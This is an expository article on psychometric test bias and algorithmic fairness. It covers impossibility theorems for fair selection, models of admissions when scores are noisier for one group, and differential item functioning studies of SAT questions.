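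In *The Attack of the Psychometricians*, Borsboom (2006) complains that psychologists took little notice of Millsap's proof. Two years after it appeared, the main American professional standards for testing still described equal regression lines as a broadly accepted definition of an unbiased test. In 2000, John Hunter and Frank Schmidt wrote that the question of test bias was "scientifically dead" because studies rarely found violations of prediction invariance. Borsboom replies that if prediction invariance really does hold, the question needs urgent study.

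Judging bias by prediction can also give contradictory results, as Michael Birnbaum described in 1979. If we predict grades from test scores, the lower-scoring group may get lower grades than predicted, so the test seems to favour it. If we use the same data to predict test scores from grades, members of that group may have lower test scores than other people with the same grades, so the test seems biased against it. Both patterns can occur when the test is unbiased.

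### Earlier and later impossibility results

In the 1970s, researchers found similar conflicts between definitions of fair selection, using a criterion such as college grades instead of θ. Thorndike proposed in 1971 that the number of people selected, divided by the number who are qualified, should be the same for each group. With θ as the criterion, this ratio is 1.20 for the lower-scoring group in the table and 1.07 for the other, so the procedure seems to favour the lower-scoring group. Nancy Cole's definition requires equal sensitivity, and by that definition the same procedure disfavours the lower-scoring group.

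Richard Darlington expressed several of these ideas as correlations, also in 1971. In a graph of his that Hutchinson and Mitchell reproduce, the correlation between group and criterion is 0.2. If the correlation between test and criterion is 0.5, his formulas show that Cleary's definition, based on equal prediction, requires a correlation of 0.4 between group and test score, while Thorndike's requires 0.2. A third definition, under which people with equal performance on the criterion must have equal scores on average, requires 0.1. A fourth requires scores to be unrelated to group, so the correlation must be zero. Darlington saw Thorndike's definition as a compromise between Cleary's and the third, and warned that "a compromise may end up satisfying nobody". He also proved that Cleary's and Thorndike's definitions can agree only if the test predicts perfectly or the groups do not differ on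 the criterion.

The definition that gives 0.1 resembles measurement invariance, but it uses the criterion instead of θ. Borsboom and colleagues note that some of their inequalities have counterparts in the 1970s literature, which can be obtained by replacing θ with the score and the score with the criterion. The mathematics is the same, but the 1970s version assumes that people with equal scores have the same distribution of later performance, while the 2008 version assumes that people with equal θ have the same distribution of scores. By Millsap's result, the two assumptions rarely hold together for the same test when the groups differ.

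Computer scientists later proved similar impossibility results, apparently without knowing about the 2008 theorem. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) consider three conditions for algorithms that give each person a probability of some outcome, such as repaying a loan. The first, calibration, requires that 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 in each group have the outcome, and likewise for every other score. The second requires that people who have the outcome have the same average score in both groups, and the third requires the same for people who do not have it. No algorithm can meet all three conditions unless it predicts perfectly or the outcome is equally common in both groups. An algorithm can approximately meet them only if one of these exceptions is approximately true.

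Alexandra Chouldechova proved a similar result in 2017 for yes-or-no predictions, which follows from Bayes' theorem. If p is the share of a group that is qualified, then

PPV / (1 − PPV) = p / (1 − p) × sensitivity / (1 − specificity),

where PPV is the positive predictive value. Suppose a test has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% in both groups. If 13% of one group and 29% of the other are qualified, the positive predictive values are 54% and 77%. (Petersen and Novick claimed in 1976 that equal sensitivity and specificity would also require equal shares of qualified people. Hutchinson and Mitchell point out that this is a mistake.)

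These two results need no measurement model. They hold for biased tests, for any distribution of ability and for any recorded outcome, even one that is a poor guide to θ. But they show only that some of the measures must differ, not which ones or in whose favour. Borsboom and colleagues make the much stronger assumption that the test works in the same way at every level of θ. This lets them show that all four measures differ, and in which direction, for groups with equal spreads. Heesen and Romeijn draw much the same comparison.

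Chouldechova's result also shows that separate cut-offs for the two groups could not make all four measures equal, contrary to the impression the 2008 paper gives. In the example, lowering the cut-off for the lower-scoring group to about 1186 would raise its sensitivity to 81%, the same as in the other group, but would reduce its positive predictive value from 64% to 61%, further from the other group's 76%.

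### Whether unequal error rates are unfair

If fairness requires all these measures to be equal, then fair selection is nearly always impossible. The philosopher Brian Hedden thinks fairness requires almost none of them to be equal. In a thought experiment in his *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), each person receives a coin labelled with its chance of landing heads and is randomly assigned to one of two rooms. An algorithm uses the labelled chance as the person's risk score and predicts heads if it is above one half.

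In room A, 12 people have coins with a 0.75 chance of heads and 8 have coins with a 0.125 chance. In room B, 10 people have coins with a 0.6 chance and 10 have coins with a 0.4 chance. If the coins land in proportion to their labels, 10 of the 20 coins in each room come up heads. Of the coins that land heads, the algorithm wrongly predicts tails for one in room A and four in room B. Of those that land tails, it wrongly predicts heads for three in room A and four in room B. The predictive values also differ between the rooms. Of the eleven statistical criteria that Hedden considers, the algorithm satisfies only calibration.

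Hedden argues that nobody in room B has been treated unfairly, because the algorithm takes no account of the rooms and no other method could be expected to predict as well. The other ten criteria therefore can't be necessary for fairness, although violating them may be some evidence that a procedure is unfair. Long's *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues against one of them, equal false positive rates. The errors in room B have much the same cause as those in the theorem. Most of the coins in the room are close to one half, where mistakes are common, just as qualified people in a lower-scoring group tend to be close to the standard.

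The argument's logic seems sound, since one fair procedure that violates a criterion shows that fairness does not require that criterion. The argument is harder to apply to admissions, because a coin's label gives its exact chance, while a test score is a noisy estimate of θ. Because of shrinkage, equal scores on an unbiased test imply different expected values of θ in the two groups, and the college would have to use group means to calibrate them.

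Hedden recognizes this problem. If the coins had no labels, but we knew that every coin in room A had a chance of 0.1 and every coin in room B a chance of 0.3, an algorithm would have to use the room to be calibrated. Hedden is inclined to keep calibration and let the algorithm use group membership. In admissions, that would mean preferring the applicant from the higher-scoring group when two applicants have the same score.

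The statistician Howard Wainer, whom Borsboom and colleagues quote, would allow group information in a medical or educational diagnosis, where the aim is accuracy. But he regards a selection test as a contest, and thinks it improper to choose between people with equal scores by how educated their mothers might be. Borsboom and colleagues tend to agree, but point out that ignoring group information also has drawbacks. More of the people accepted from the lower-scoring group will be unqualified, and others may notice and become prejudiced against the whole group, which may then harm its members' performance.

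Some replies to Hedden question the comparison with coins. One of them, *People are not coins*, which Hertweck wrote with Eleonora Viganò, Christoph Heitz and Michele Loi, holds that morally distinct types of prediction need different fairness constraints (summarized in Hertweck 2023). A coin's label describes that coin, whereas a college predicts Maya's grades from the records of other students who had scores like hers. She might reasonably ask why the errors of generalizing from other people should fall more heavily on one group.

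Some papers question whether fairness requires calibration. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* argues that we do not regard a lack of calibration as unfair bias in ordinary hiring, and that it is hard to see why algorithms should be different. In *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, Nielsen and Stewart (2024) propose a weaker condition called spanning, which keeps some of calibration's attractive properties. Unlike calibration, spanning is compatible with equal sensitivity and specificity in nontrivial cases, so the conflict depends partly on how strict a condition we place on scores.

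The theorem gives some support to Hedden's view. A qualified applicant in the lower-scoring group has the same chance of acceptance as an applicant from the other group with the same θ. The difference between 77.5% and 81.2% appears only when we average over people with different abilities, so it does not show that anyone would have had a better chance with the same ability in the other group. But a larger share of one group's qualified members lose places because of noise, and they would gain more from a better test. That seems a good reason for a college to care about the gap even if it isn't unfair.

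Many of the 1970s researchers stopped looking for a single statistical definition of fairness. Petersen and Novick argued for weighing the benefits and harms of each decision, including the benefit of reducing disadvantage. *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) argues that the statistical properties of algorithms have at best an unclear relationship with what happens to people. An admissions office could equalize any rate in the table without knowing whether the students it admits will get the teaching they need.

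### Whether the groups differ in θ

None of these theorems establishes whether real groups differ in θ. The 2008 theorem and Millsap's result assume that they do. In the earlier example of a biased test, both groups had a true mean of 1100, and the test took 100 points off everyone in one of them. The scores would look the same as those behind the table, but the error rates are very different. In the group whose scores are too low, sensitivity is 51% instead of 77.5%, and positive predictive value is 92% instead of 64%, so its accepted members are more likely, rather than less likely, to be qualified than those of the other group.

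Millsap and Meredith (1992) conclude in *Inferential conditions in the statistical detection of measurement bias* that studies that use only observed measures cannot, in general, show whether a test is biased.

Researchers can make progress by adding assumptions. In *High-Stakes Testing Case Study*, Culpepper, Aguinis and colleagues (2019) examined measurement and prediction together, using data on students who entered 176 American colleges between 2006 and 2008. They modelled school grades and the three SAT sections of the time as measures of one common ability. Black students scored nearly a third of a standard deviation lower in SAT mathematics than white students with the same estimated ability. When the researchers allowed for noise in the scores, nearly a quarter of the statistically significant group differences in predicted college grades were no longer significant, which fits Millsap's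 account of how such differences can arise. But such models also need an unbiased measure as an anchor. If school grades were the anchor and teachers marked one group too generously, the SAT would appear biased against that group even if it was not.

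## Mathematical results: selection when scores are less precise for one group

The theorem of Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts concerns groups that differ in θ and take an equally noisy test. Economists have studied the opposite case, in which the groups have the same distribution of θ but the scores are noisier for one of them. This could happen if an admissions officer knows what an A means at a familiar school but not at an unfamiliar one. The group with the noisier scores may get more or fewer places than the other group, depending on how the college uses the scores.

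### Phelps's model

In 1972 the economist Edmund Phelps described an employer who sees a job applicant's test score and group but not the applicant's skill. The employer pays each worker a wage equal to the skill it expects given the score and group, so Kelley's formula gives the wage. Fang and Moro (2010), in *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action*, divide Phelps's model into two cases. In one, the groups differ in average skill and the test is equally noisy for both. In the other, the groups have the same distribution of skill but the test is noisier for one of them.

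Later authors contributed much of the work on the case where both groups have equal average skill. According to *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets* (Aigner and Cain, 1977), Phelps assumed in most of his paper that the noise was equal for both groups, and that black workers' skill was lower on average and more variable than white workers'. Aigner and Cain preferred to assume equal average skill and a test that was less reliable for black workers.

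Unequal noise does not change a group's average pay in this model. A high scorer from the noisier group earns less than a high scorer from the other group, because the employer shrinks her score further towards the average, but a low scorer from the noisier group earns more for the same reason. These effects no longer cancel out when the employer hires only people with high expected skill, because a low scorer gains nothing from a higher estimate if she is still rejected. Aigner and Cain give an extreme example, in which the test measures white workers' skill perfectly but provides no information about black workers' skill. An employer who hires only people of above-average expected skill then hires half the white workers and no black workers, although the groups are equally skilled. They thought this model more relevant to college admissions than to the labour market.

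### One example under two rules

Suppose a college has the same number of applicants from groups A and B, and θ has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 in both. The scores have no bias, but the noise variance is 0.25 in A and 1 in B, so the reliability is 0.8 in A and 0.5 in B.

A group-blind college might admit everyone who scores above 1.65. Noise spreads the scores out, giving them a standard deviation of 1.12 in A and 1.41 in B. Group B therefore has more very high scores, and the college admits about 7% of A and 12% of B.

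A group-aware college would use Kelley's formula, which gives an estimate of 0.8X for members of A and 0.5X for members of B. If it admits everyone with an estimate above 1.04, members of A need a score above 1.30 and members of B need a score above 2.08. The college fills almost the same number of places as before, but admits about 12% of A and 7% of B.

The admission rates have swapped. If σ is the standard deviation of θ, then

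SD(X) = σ / √ρ and SD(E[θ | X]) = σ√ρ.

Noise therefore widens the distribution of scores but narrows the distribution of estimates by the same factor. With groups of equal size and a fixed number of places, switching from one rule to the other swaps the two groups' admission rates.

An applicant with a θ of 2 is in about the top 2% of either group. Under the group-blind rule, she has a 76% chance of admission if she belongs to A and a 64% chance if she belongs to B. Under the group-aware rule, her chances are 92% and 47%. Her chances are better in A under both rules, even though the group-blind rule admits more people from B.

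The extra places that B gets under the group-blind rule go to its weaker members. Someone with a θ of 1 has a 26% chance of admission in B and a 10% chance in A, because large positive errors in the score are more common in B. The group-aware rule reverses this advantage (14% in B and 27% in A), and everyone in B with a θ above 0.52 has a lower chance than an equally able member of A. An audit that compared only admission rates would show that the group-blind rule favours B, but not that it disadvantages B's best applicants.

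### Minimum selection ratios

In *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance*, Emelianov, Gast and colleagues (2020) studied the group-blind rule. They call unequal noise "implicit variance" because they think decision-makers are often unaware of it. They asked how requiring each group's selection rate to be at least some fraction γ of the other's affects the quality of the people selected. A γ of 0.8 gives the four-fifths rule from American guidelines on employee selection, and a γ of 1 requires equal rates.

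They proved that equal rates always raise the average θ of those selected above what the group-blind rule achieves, unless the college admits exactly half its applicants. A smaller γ gives a smaller improvement, or none if the group-blind rule already satisfies it. For the example, the normal model gives these results when the college admits 9.6% of all applicants:

| Rule | Score needed in A | Score needed in B | Admitted from A | Admitted from B | Average θ of those admitted | Chance at θ = 2 in A | Chance at θ = 2 in B |
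|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group-blind | 1.65 | 1.65 | 7% | 12% | 1.37 | 76% | 64% |
| Four-fifths | 1.53 | 1.76 | 9% | 11% | 1.40 | 83% | 59% |
| Equal rates | 1.46 | 1.85 | 10% | 10% | 1.42 | 86% | 56% |
| Group-aware | 1.30 | 2.08 | 12% | 7% | 1.44 | 92% | 47% |

The proof uses the fact that average quality is a concave function of the share of places given to one group, rising to a single peak and then falling. The group-aware rule reaches the peak, the group-blind rule gives B too many places, and admitting both groups at equal rates gives B a share between those two. If the college admitted more than half its applicants, the group-blind rule would give B too few places, because the noise would push more of B's members below a low cut-off.

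People usually propose minimum ratios to help a disadvantaged group. In this model, a selective college that adopts one takes places from the group with noisier scores, which may well be the disadvantaged one. Each step down the table raises the average quality of the admitted class but also widens the gap between equally able applicants. For applicants with a θ of 2, the gap grows from 12 points at the top of the table to 45 at the bottom.

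Many employers make a shortlist and then examine the people on it more closely. Emelianov and colleagues modelled this by assuming the employer observes θ for everyone on the shortlist. Requiring equal shortlisting rates for the two groups still helps if the list is only slightly longer than the number of places, or if it includes more than half the applicants. For lists between those lengths, the requirement can do harm. In their simulations it raised average quality by as much as 40% and never lowered it by more than 2%, even though the standard deviation of the noise was up to fifteen times as large in one group as in the other.

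Emelianov and colleagues also tested the rule on data in which the groups differ. They took the results of 384,977 candidates in India's 2009 engineering entrance exam, treated each candidate's actual mark as θ, and added artificial noise. The mean mark was 30.8 for men and 21.2 for women, and men's marks were also more spread out. When the noise was much larger for women, equal selection rates improved the average quality of a small selected group by up to about 30%. When the noise was similar for both sexes, equal rates lowered quality by around 2%, because more men had very high marks. So their theorem does not necessarily hold when the groups have different distributions of θ.

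### Bias instead of noise

Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan reached a similar conclusion in 2018 by modeling a different kind of error. In their model, which Emelianov and colleagues summarize, an employer sees the true quality of candidates from one group but unknowingly divides the quality of everyone in the other group by a number β greater than 1. They studied the Rooney rule, named after a policy for hiring American football coaches, which requires employers to interview at least one candidate from the underrepresented group. If the bias is large enough, the rule raises the expected quality of the interviewees, because the employer was passing over someone better than the weakest person on its list.

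In both models a fairness rule can improve selection, but the group that benefits is different. Bias keeps the undervalued group out, so the Rooney rule helps that group, whereas noise lets too many of the noisier group into a small selection, so a minimum ratio helps the other group. An employer who learned β could rescale the scores to remove the bias and make no more mistakes. A college that learns how noisy its scores are can weigh them better but still cannot recover anyone's θ.

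Bias and noise can offset each other's effects on admission rates. If the test in the example also lowered every B member's score by 0.44 points, the group-blind cut-off of 1.65 would admit 7% of each group. Someone comparing only the admission rates would see no sign that the test was both biased against B and noisier for its members.

### A college that knows the noise

Applications usually contain more than one piece of evidence. Garg, Li and Monachou (2026), in *Dropping Standardized Testing for Admissions Trades Off Information and Access*, model a college that sees several scores X₁, …, X_K for each applicant, such as grades, letters of recommendation and a test result. Let b_gk be the bias of score k in group g, let p_gk be its precision, and let P_g be the sum of the precisions. The college knows all of these, and it knows that θ has the same mean μ and variance σ² in both groups.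 Its estimate is

E[θ | X₁, …, X_K, g] = (μ/σ² + Σ p_gk (X_k − b_gk)) / (1/σ² + P_g).

Each score counts in proportion to its precision. The bias does no harm, because the college subtracts it. With a single unbiased score, the formula reduces to Kelley's. The variance of the estimates within a group is

σ² × P_g / (1/σ² + P_g),

where the fraction is the reliability of the whole application. In the example, P is 4 in A and 1 in B, which gives the reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.5.

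Garg and colleagues judge the college by three measures. Academic merit is the average θ of the students it admits. The diversity level is the share of those students who come from B. The individual fairness gap is the difference between the admission chances of two people with the same θ, one from each group. They prove that if a college admits fewer than half its applicants and B's applications have the lower total precision, B gets less than its share of places, its admitted students have a lower average θ than A's (1.35 compared with 1.48 in the example), and its ablest members are less likely to be admitted than equally able members of A. The gap narrows for extremely able people, because even a very noisy score is then high enough for admission. In the example, it is widest at a θ of about 1.9 and is less than 3 percentage points at a θ of 4.

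They also report a simulation in which a college that ignores group membership has a larger individual fairness gap at every level of θ than one that uses it, which seems to contradict the table above. This is probably because the parameters they list for these simulations include a bias against B of four standard deviations of θ, which only the group-aware college removes. So whether group-aware estimates narrow or widen the gap depends on how much of the error is bias rather than noise.

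### Dropping a test

Garg and colleagues then ask what happens if the college stops requiring a test. If everyone can take the test, dropping it always lowers academic merit in both groups, because the college has less information. Dropping it increases diversity, meaning B's share of places, if and only if it brings the ratio of A's reliability to B's closer to 1.

Suppose the college in the example adds a test with a noise variance of 0.5 in both groups. The reliability of the whole application rises from 0.8 to 0.86 in A and from 0.5 to 0.75 in B. The gain is larger for B because the college knew less about B's members to begin with. B's share of places rises from 37% to 46%, and the average θ of those admitted rises from 1.44 to 1.59. If the college dropped this test to admit more people from B, it would admit fewer.

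The result can change if some people cannot take the test, perhaps because of its cost or the distance to a test centre. Garg and colleagues assume that people without a score cannot apply to a college that requires one. They prove that dropping the test raises B's share of places if and only if the proportion of B with access to the test is below a threshold. For each group, a similar threshold determines whether dropping the test raises the average θ of its admitted students.

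In the example, suppose everyone in A can take the test and access in B is unrelated to θ. Dropping the test then raises B's share when fewer than about two thirds of B have access, but it raises the average θ of the whole class only when fewer than about one third do. When access in B is between those two levels, the college faces a trade-off, because dropping the test raises B's share but lowers the average θ. Dropping the test improves both measures when access is below that range and worsens both when access is above it.

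To see which case might arise in practice, Garg and colleagues ran simulations with data on students who entered the University of Texas at Austin between 1992 and 1997. They used grades from after the first year of college as θ and grouped students by whether their high schools served richer (A) or poorer (B) families. Class rank was a noisier guide to later grades for students from poorer schools, with a noise standard deviation of 2.65 grade points compared with 2.00 for students from richer schools. Test scores were noisier than class rank in both groups, but slightly less noisy for students from poorer schools (3.11 compared with 3.30). First-year college grades were the least noisy, with a standard deviation just under 1 in both groups.

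Each simulation had 10,000 applicants, half from each group, competing for 1,000 places. Everyone in group A took the test, but only 40% of group B did. In one version, the 40% were chosen at random. In the other, students knew their own grades and paid to take the test only if they had a good enough chance of getting in.

| Other evidence | Who takes the test in B | Average grade with test | Average grade without test | Share from B with test | Share from B without test |
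|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class rank | Random 40% | 3.38 | 3.33 | 23.7% | 35.7% |
| Class rank | Those with the best chances | 3.42 | 3.33 | 40.8% | 35.7% |
| First-year grades | Random 40% | 3.66 | 3.74 | 29.4% | 52.4% |
| First-year grades | Those with the best chances | 3.76 | 3.74 | 52.5% | 52.4% |

Requiring the test does little harm if most of the students who skip it would have been rejected anyway. If they are a random part of the group, the college loses many strong applicants, and dropping the test helps on both measures as long as the other evidence is good. The most important unknown is therefore the ability of the students who don't take the test, which a college cannot learn from its own applicants.

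Garg and colleagues warn against treating these figures as findings about the University of Texas. More than 99.9% of the real applicants had test scores, so the barriers in the simulation are invented. College grades also depend on a student's choice of subject and on difficulties during college. These grades exist only for people who enrolled. The university chose those people partly by class rank and test scores, so both measures probably look noisier in the data than they would among all applicants.

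### Several colleges

A rejected applicant can often try elsewhere, and her chances depend on whether the colleges make the same mistakes. Under the group-aware rule, the member of B with a θ of 2 has a 47% chance of admission. If two colleges use that rule and their errors are independent, her chance of getting into at least one is 72%, but it is still 47% if both rely on the same test score.

Castera, Loiseau and Pradelski (2022), in *Correlation of rankings in matching markets*, study what happens when the scores that different colleges give to the same student are more closely correlated in one group than in another. Students in the group with the higher correlation are more likely to get no place, even if every college's ranking represents all groups equally at every level. But a higher correlation in any group means that more students in all groups get their first choice. When colleges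 rank students more similarly, the same students clear the cut-offs at several colleges, so the colleges have to lower their cut-offs to fill their places.

Such differences can arise when more people in one group take a common test, or when colleges use the same algorithm and it has better data on one group. Castera and colleagues also give an example that involves no error. In Chile's school admissions in 2023, 21.3% of disadvantaged students had priority at a school because a sibling attended it, compared with 15.6% of other students. This priority normally applies at only one school, so it makes a student's rankings at different schools less alike.

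This result slightly weakens the case against noisy scores. If two colleges' errors are independent, the correlation between their scores within a group equals the reliability, which is 0.8 in A and 0.5 in B. Members of B rejected by one college are therefore more likely to get a real second chance at the other. A shared test reduces that chance, even though it makes each college's estimates more accurate.

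Competition also affects which test policy a college should choose. Garg and colleagues consider two colleges. All students prefer the first, which is the only one that requires a test. The strongest students take the test, and so do some weaker students, who could not get into the second college. Students in the middle may skip the test and accept a safe place at the second college. In some cases, the preferred college ends up with a lower average θ than the other. When the test is expensive enough, each college may do best to drop it if the other does.

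Bentley, Sen and Ziani (2026), in *The Impact of Competition on Outcomes of Score-Based College Admissions*, study two universities that use the same noisy score, without group differences. Students admitted to both usually choose the more selective one. A slightly less selective university can therefore gain more and better students by raising its cut-off just above its rival's. Someone who saw only that university's data from before and after the change could easily conclude that it had become better at measuring applicants.

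### More noise and a better average

All the colleges so far had a fixed number of places, but in a licensing exam everyone above the cut-off passes. *Decision Noise in Threshold Selection* (Lu and Smits, 2026) shows that scaling up the noise can never raise the average θ of the people selected when the number of places is fixed, but sometimes can when the cut-off is fixed.

With normal curves and noise unrelated to θ, this happens only if more than about 80% of people would pass a perfectly accurate exam. Suppose 90% of both groups in the example deserve a licence, so the standard and the cut-off are both −1.28. The exam passes 87% of A and 82% of B. The average θ of those who pass is 0.21 in A and 0.23 in B. It would be 0.19 in both groups with a perfect exam. The averages are higher with the noisy exam because noise causes many people who are only just good enough to fail, which removes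 them from the average.

The exam is still worse for B. Lu and Smits weight each wrong decision by the distance between the person's θ and the cut-off. This weighted error never falls as noise increases, and in the example it is about four times as large in B as in A. An auditor who saw that licence-holders from B performed slightly better might conclude that the examiners had held B to a higher standard, although the cut-off was the same for everyone.

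A decision-maker who adjusts for noise gets a different result. Bentley and colleagues describe universities that admit anyone whose expected quality is above a fixed standard. If that standard is above average and the noise increases, the universities have to demand higher scores, and both the number and the average quality of the students they admit fall.

### Equal θ and known noise

Some of the assumptions in these models matter little. Garg and colleagues expect their main conclusions to hold without normal curves, as long as the estimates are, in a suitable sense, more spread out in one group. Emelianov and colleagues simulated a distribution with a few exceptionally good candidates and found that equal selection rates still helped in most cases and never reduced quality by more than 0.1%.

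The assumption that θ has the same distribution in both groups matters much more. In the example where the test took 0.44 points off everyone in B, a group-blind cut-off of 1.65 admits 7% of each group. The scores would look the same if the test were unbiased and B's true mean were 0.44 lower. If the groups are equal and the test is biased, an applicant from B who scored 2.08 has an expected θ of 0.5 × (2.08 + 0.44) = 1.26, well above the group-aware cut-off of 1.04. If the true means differ, her expected θ is 0.5 × 2.08 − 0.5 × 0.44 = 0.82, and the college would reject her even though the group-aware cut-off would fall to about 0.88. With these group-aware cut-offs, the college would admit about 12% of A and 7% of B if the test is biased, and about 16% of A and 3% of B if the true means differ.

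Noisier scores for one group may also cause groups that start with equal θ to diverge. Fang and Moro describe a model by Shelly Lundberg and Richard Startz in which workers decide how much to invest in their skills before they apply for jobs. Employers shrink noisy scores towards the average, so a worker in the group with noisier scores gets less of the benefit of any skill she acquires. Her best investment is proportional to the reliability of the score. With reliabilities of 0.8 for A and 0.5 for B, members of B would invest five eighths as much as members of A.

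The college must also know how noisy the scores are in each group. If it wrongly believed that the noise was equal, it would shrink everyone's score by the same factor. That would leave the order of applicants unchanged, so it would admit the same people as a group-blind college, 7% of A and 12% of B.

The spread of the scores does not show how much of it is noise. In the example, scores have a variance of 2 in B. This could come from a θ variance of 1 and a noise variance of 1, or from a θ variance of 1.75 and the same noise variance as in A, 0.25. Phelps's assumption that skill was more variable among black workers resembles the second case. A score of 2 implies an expected θ of 1.6 in A. In B, it implies 1.0 in the first case and 1.75 in the second, so the college would rank a high scorer from B below an equally high scorer from A in the first case and above in the second.

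A college could find this out by testing, unlike the gap between the group means. It could give some members of B two equivalent tests on different days. If the errors on the two days are independent, the scores would have a correlation of about 0.5 in the first case and 0.875 in the second.

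## Studies of test questions

Repeating a test shows how noisy its scores are but doesn't reveal bias, because a question that is unfair to one group will be just as unfair the second time. Test developers look for bias by examining questions one at a time. A question shows differential item functioning (DIF) if it is harder for one group than for another among people with the same θ.

### A biased question

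A common model gives the chance that someone answers question j correctly as

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w)), where w = d_j + a_j θ + c_j G.

Here d_j measures how easy the question is, and a_j measures how sharply it separates people with high θ from people with low θ. G is 1 for members of group B and 0 for members of group A, so c_j is the question's bias for or against B. If c_j is zero, the question has no DIF.

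Suppose a mathematics question has d = 0, a = 1 and c = −0.5, perhaps because it uses notation that B's schools rarely teach. The chances of a correct answer are then:

| θ | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 26.9% | 18.2% |
| 0 | 50.0% | 37.8% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 62.2% |

Members of B do as well on this question as members of A whose θ is half a unit lower.

Comparing the groups' overall success rates would not isolate this bias. If 60% of A has a θ of 1 and 40% has a θ of −1, and the proportions are reversed in B, then 55% of A and 45% of B will answer correctly even when c is zero.

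Testers do not know anyone's θ, so they usually compare people with the same total score. Dorans (2010), in *Unfair Treatment vs. Confirmation Bias?*, describes the standardization method used at ETS, the company that developed the SAT for College Board. The method takes A's success rate on a question at each total score, calculates what B's overall success rate would be if B had the same rate at each score, and subtracts this prediction from B's actual rate. If the rows of the table are three score levels containing 40%, 40% and 20% of B, the predicted rate is 45% and the actual rate is 35%, a difference of about −0.10. Ten questions like this would lower B's average by one mark.

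ETS decides which questions to flag using the related Mantel–Haenszel procedure, which compares the two groups' odds of a correct answer at each score level. (In the example, B's odds are 0.61 times A's at every level.) It has screened SAT questions this way since the late 1980s. Dorans reports that of 468 verbal questions used in 1999, 452 fell in the lowest category of DIF between black and white test-takers, 15 in the middle and one in the highest. Black test-takers did better on the question in the highest category than white test-takers with the same total score.

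### The dispute over the SAT

Another ETS researcher, Roy Freedle, argued in *Correcting the SAT's Ethnic and Social-Class Bias* (2003) that the test was nevertheless biased. Among students with the same total score, black students tended to do worse than white students on easy verbal questions and better on hard ones. Inside Higher Ed summarized his theory in 2010 as being that easy questions use everyday expressions that white students pick up at home, while everyone has to study to learn the harder words. Freedle proposed giving colleges a second score, the R-SAT, based only on the harder half of the questions. He reported that it would reduce the gap between black and white students' average scores by a third and raise some individuals' verbal scores by 200 to 300 points.

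Dorans found that Freedle had mistakenly divided the number of correct answers to a question by the number of people who attempted it, instead of by everyone who took the test. Suppose 40% of each of two groups answer a late question correctly, but half of one group never reach it. Freedle's method gives that group a success rate of 80%. When Dorans included the people who left questions blank, the advantage of scoring only the hard half of the test shrank greatly. *Examining Freedle's Claims About Bias and His Proposed Solution* (Dorans and Zeller, 2004) added DIF analyses that were inconsistent with Freedle's. Freedle's data were also from before ETS started screening for DIF.

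Santelices and Wilson (2010), in *Unfair Treatment?*, repeated the study with newer data and some of the corrections ETS had asked for. They used Californian students who took SAT forms from 1994 and 1999, in samples with roughly 700 to 900 black students. They found the pattern again for black students on the verbal test, but not in mathematics or for Latino students. In one sample from 1999, the correlation between a question's DIF and the share of all test-takers who answered it correctly was −0.41, meaning that black students did relatively better on harder questions.

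Dorans replied that another of their samples had answered the same 78 questions in a different order, and the correlation there was only −0.14. He then analysed the national data for these questions, from 227,931 white and 28,753 black test-takers. The differences in success rates ranged from −0.09 to +0.06, with a standard deviation of 0.03, which he did not consider unusual. He emphasized a correlation of −0.18, which measures difficulty by the success rate of black test-takers alone. But with the measure that Santelices and Wilson used, his table gives −0.29, about midway between their two figures. The national data therefore support their pattern on this form, but the effects on individual questions were small. On the 1994 form, Dorans found a correlation of −0.02 using black test-takers' success rate.

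Dorans wrote that he had never disputed the correlation, which a 1989 ETS report had already documented. Santelices and Wilson (2015), in *The Revised SAT Score and Its Potential Benefits*, acknowledged that the pattern was less common than Freedle had reported. They also tested the R-SAT on Californian students and found that it was not significantly better than the ordinary SAT at getting minority students admitted, predicting their results or reducing overprediction.

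Howard Wainer and researchers at College Board attributed the pattern to guessing. Kelley's formula could explain how. If black students have a lower mean θ, those with a given total will have a slightly lower expected θ than white students with the same total. They will lose marks on easy questions as a result, but the difference will matter less on very hard questions, where many students of both races are guessing. The pattern could then appear without any cultural difference in the questions. Dorans offers another explanation, that hard questions are less reliable for lower-scoring groups, but he expects this to make black students do worse than predicted on hard questions, which is the opposite of what Freedle found.

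Even if the pattern is real, it doesn't show which questions are unfair. Among students with the same number of correct answers, a group that does worse on some questions must do better on others. (The SAT then deducted marks for wrong answers, so the balance was only approximate.) Verstralen (2010), in *A Different View on DIF*, argues that such differences are meaningful only as differences between questions. Freedle's pattern could mean that the easy questions are biased against black students, that the hard ones are biased in their favour, or both. Scoring only the hard half assumes that those questions are fair.

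### From questions to decisions

The size of the bias matters as well as its direction. Suppose a test has 40 questions, its scores have a standard deviation of 8 marks, and 10% of B would pass without any bias. One question that lowers B's average score by a tenth of a mark would reduce the pass rate to about 9.8%, and ten such questions would reduce it to 8.0%. A large enough study could detect the bias in each question, but a single biased question would hardly affect who is selected.

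Roger Millsap and Oi-man Kwok proposed a general way to do this calculation in 2004. They used factor models, where the absence of bias is called factorial invariance. Thissen explains in *A Selective Intellectual History of Differential Item Functioning Analysis* that this is the same idea as the absence of DIF. An analyst estimates how each question relates to θ in each group, then works out the joint distribution of θ and the total score. Setting a cut-off on each gives the groups' selection rates, sensitivities and other accuracy measures. The analyst then repeats the calculation with the biases removed and compares the results, because, by the theorem of Borsboom and colleagues, sensitivities will generally differ between groups with different θ even when every question is fair.

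Lai, Kwok and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Impact of Partial Factorial Invariance on Selection Accuracy*, give an example with four questions and two equally large groups. Group A's mean θ is half a standard deviation higher, and the test selects the top quarter of everyone. The results for group B are:

| Questions | Share of B selected | Sensitivity in B |
|---|---|---|
| No bias | 18.9% | 63.8% |
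| Three biased questions, mostly cancelling out | 18.4% | 62.7% |
| Three biased questions, two also more weakly related to θ in B | 16.1% | 52.9% |

In the middle row, one question adds 0.23 to the scores of B's members and the other two subtract 0.265 and 0.075, so the total falls by only 0.11. In the last row, the subtractions are larger, and able members of B gain less from their ability because the relation to θ is weaker. The weaker relation also reduces the reliability of the total in B from 0.60 to 0.51.

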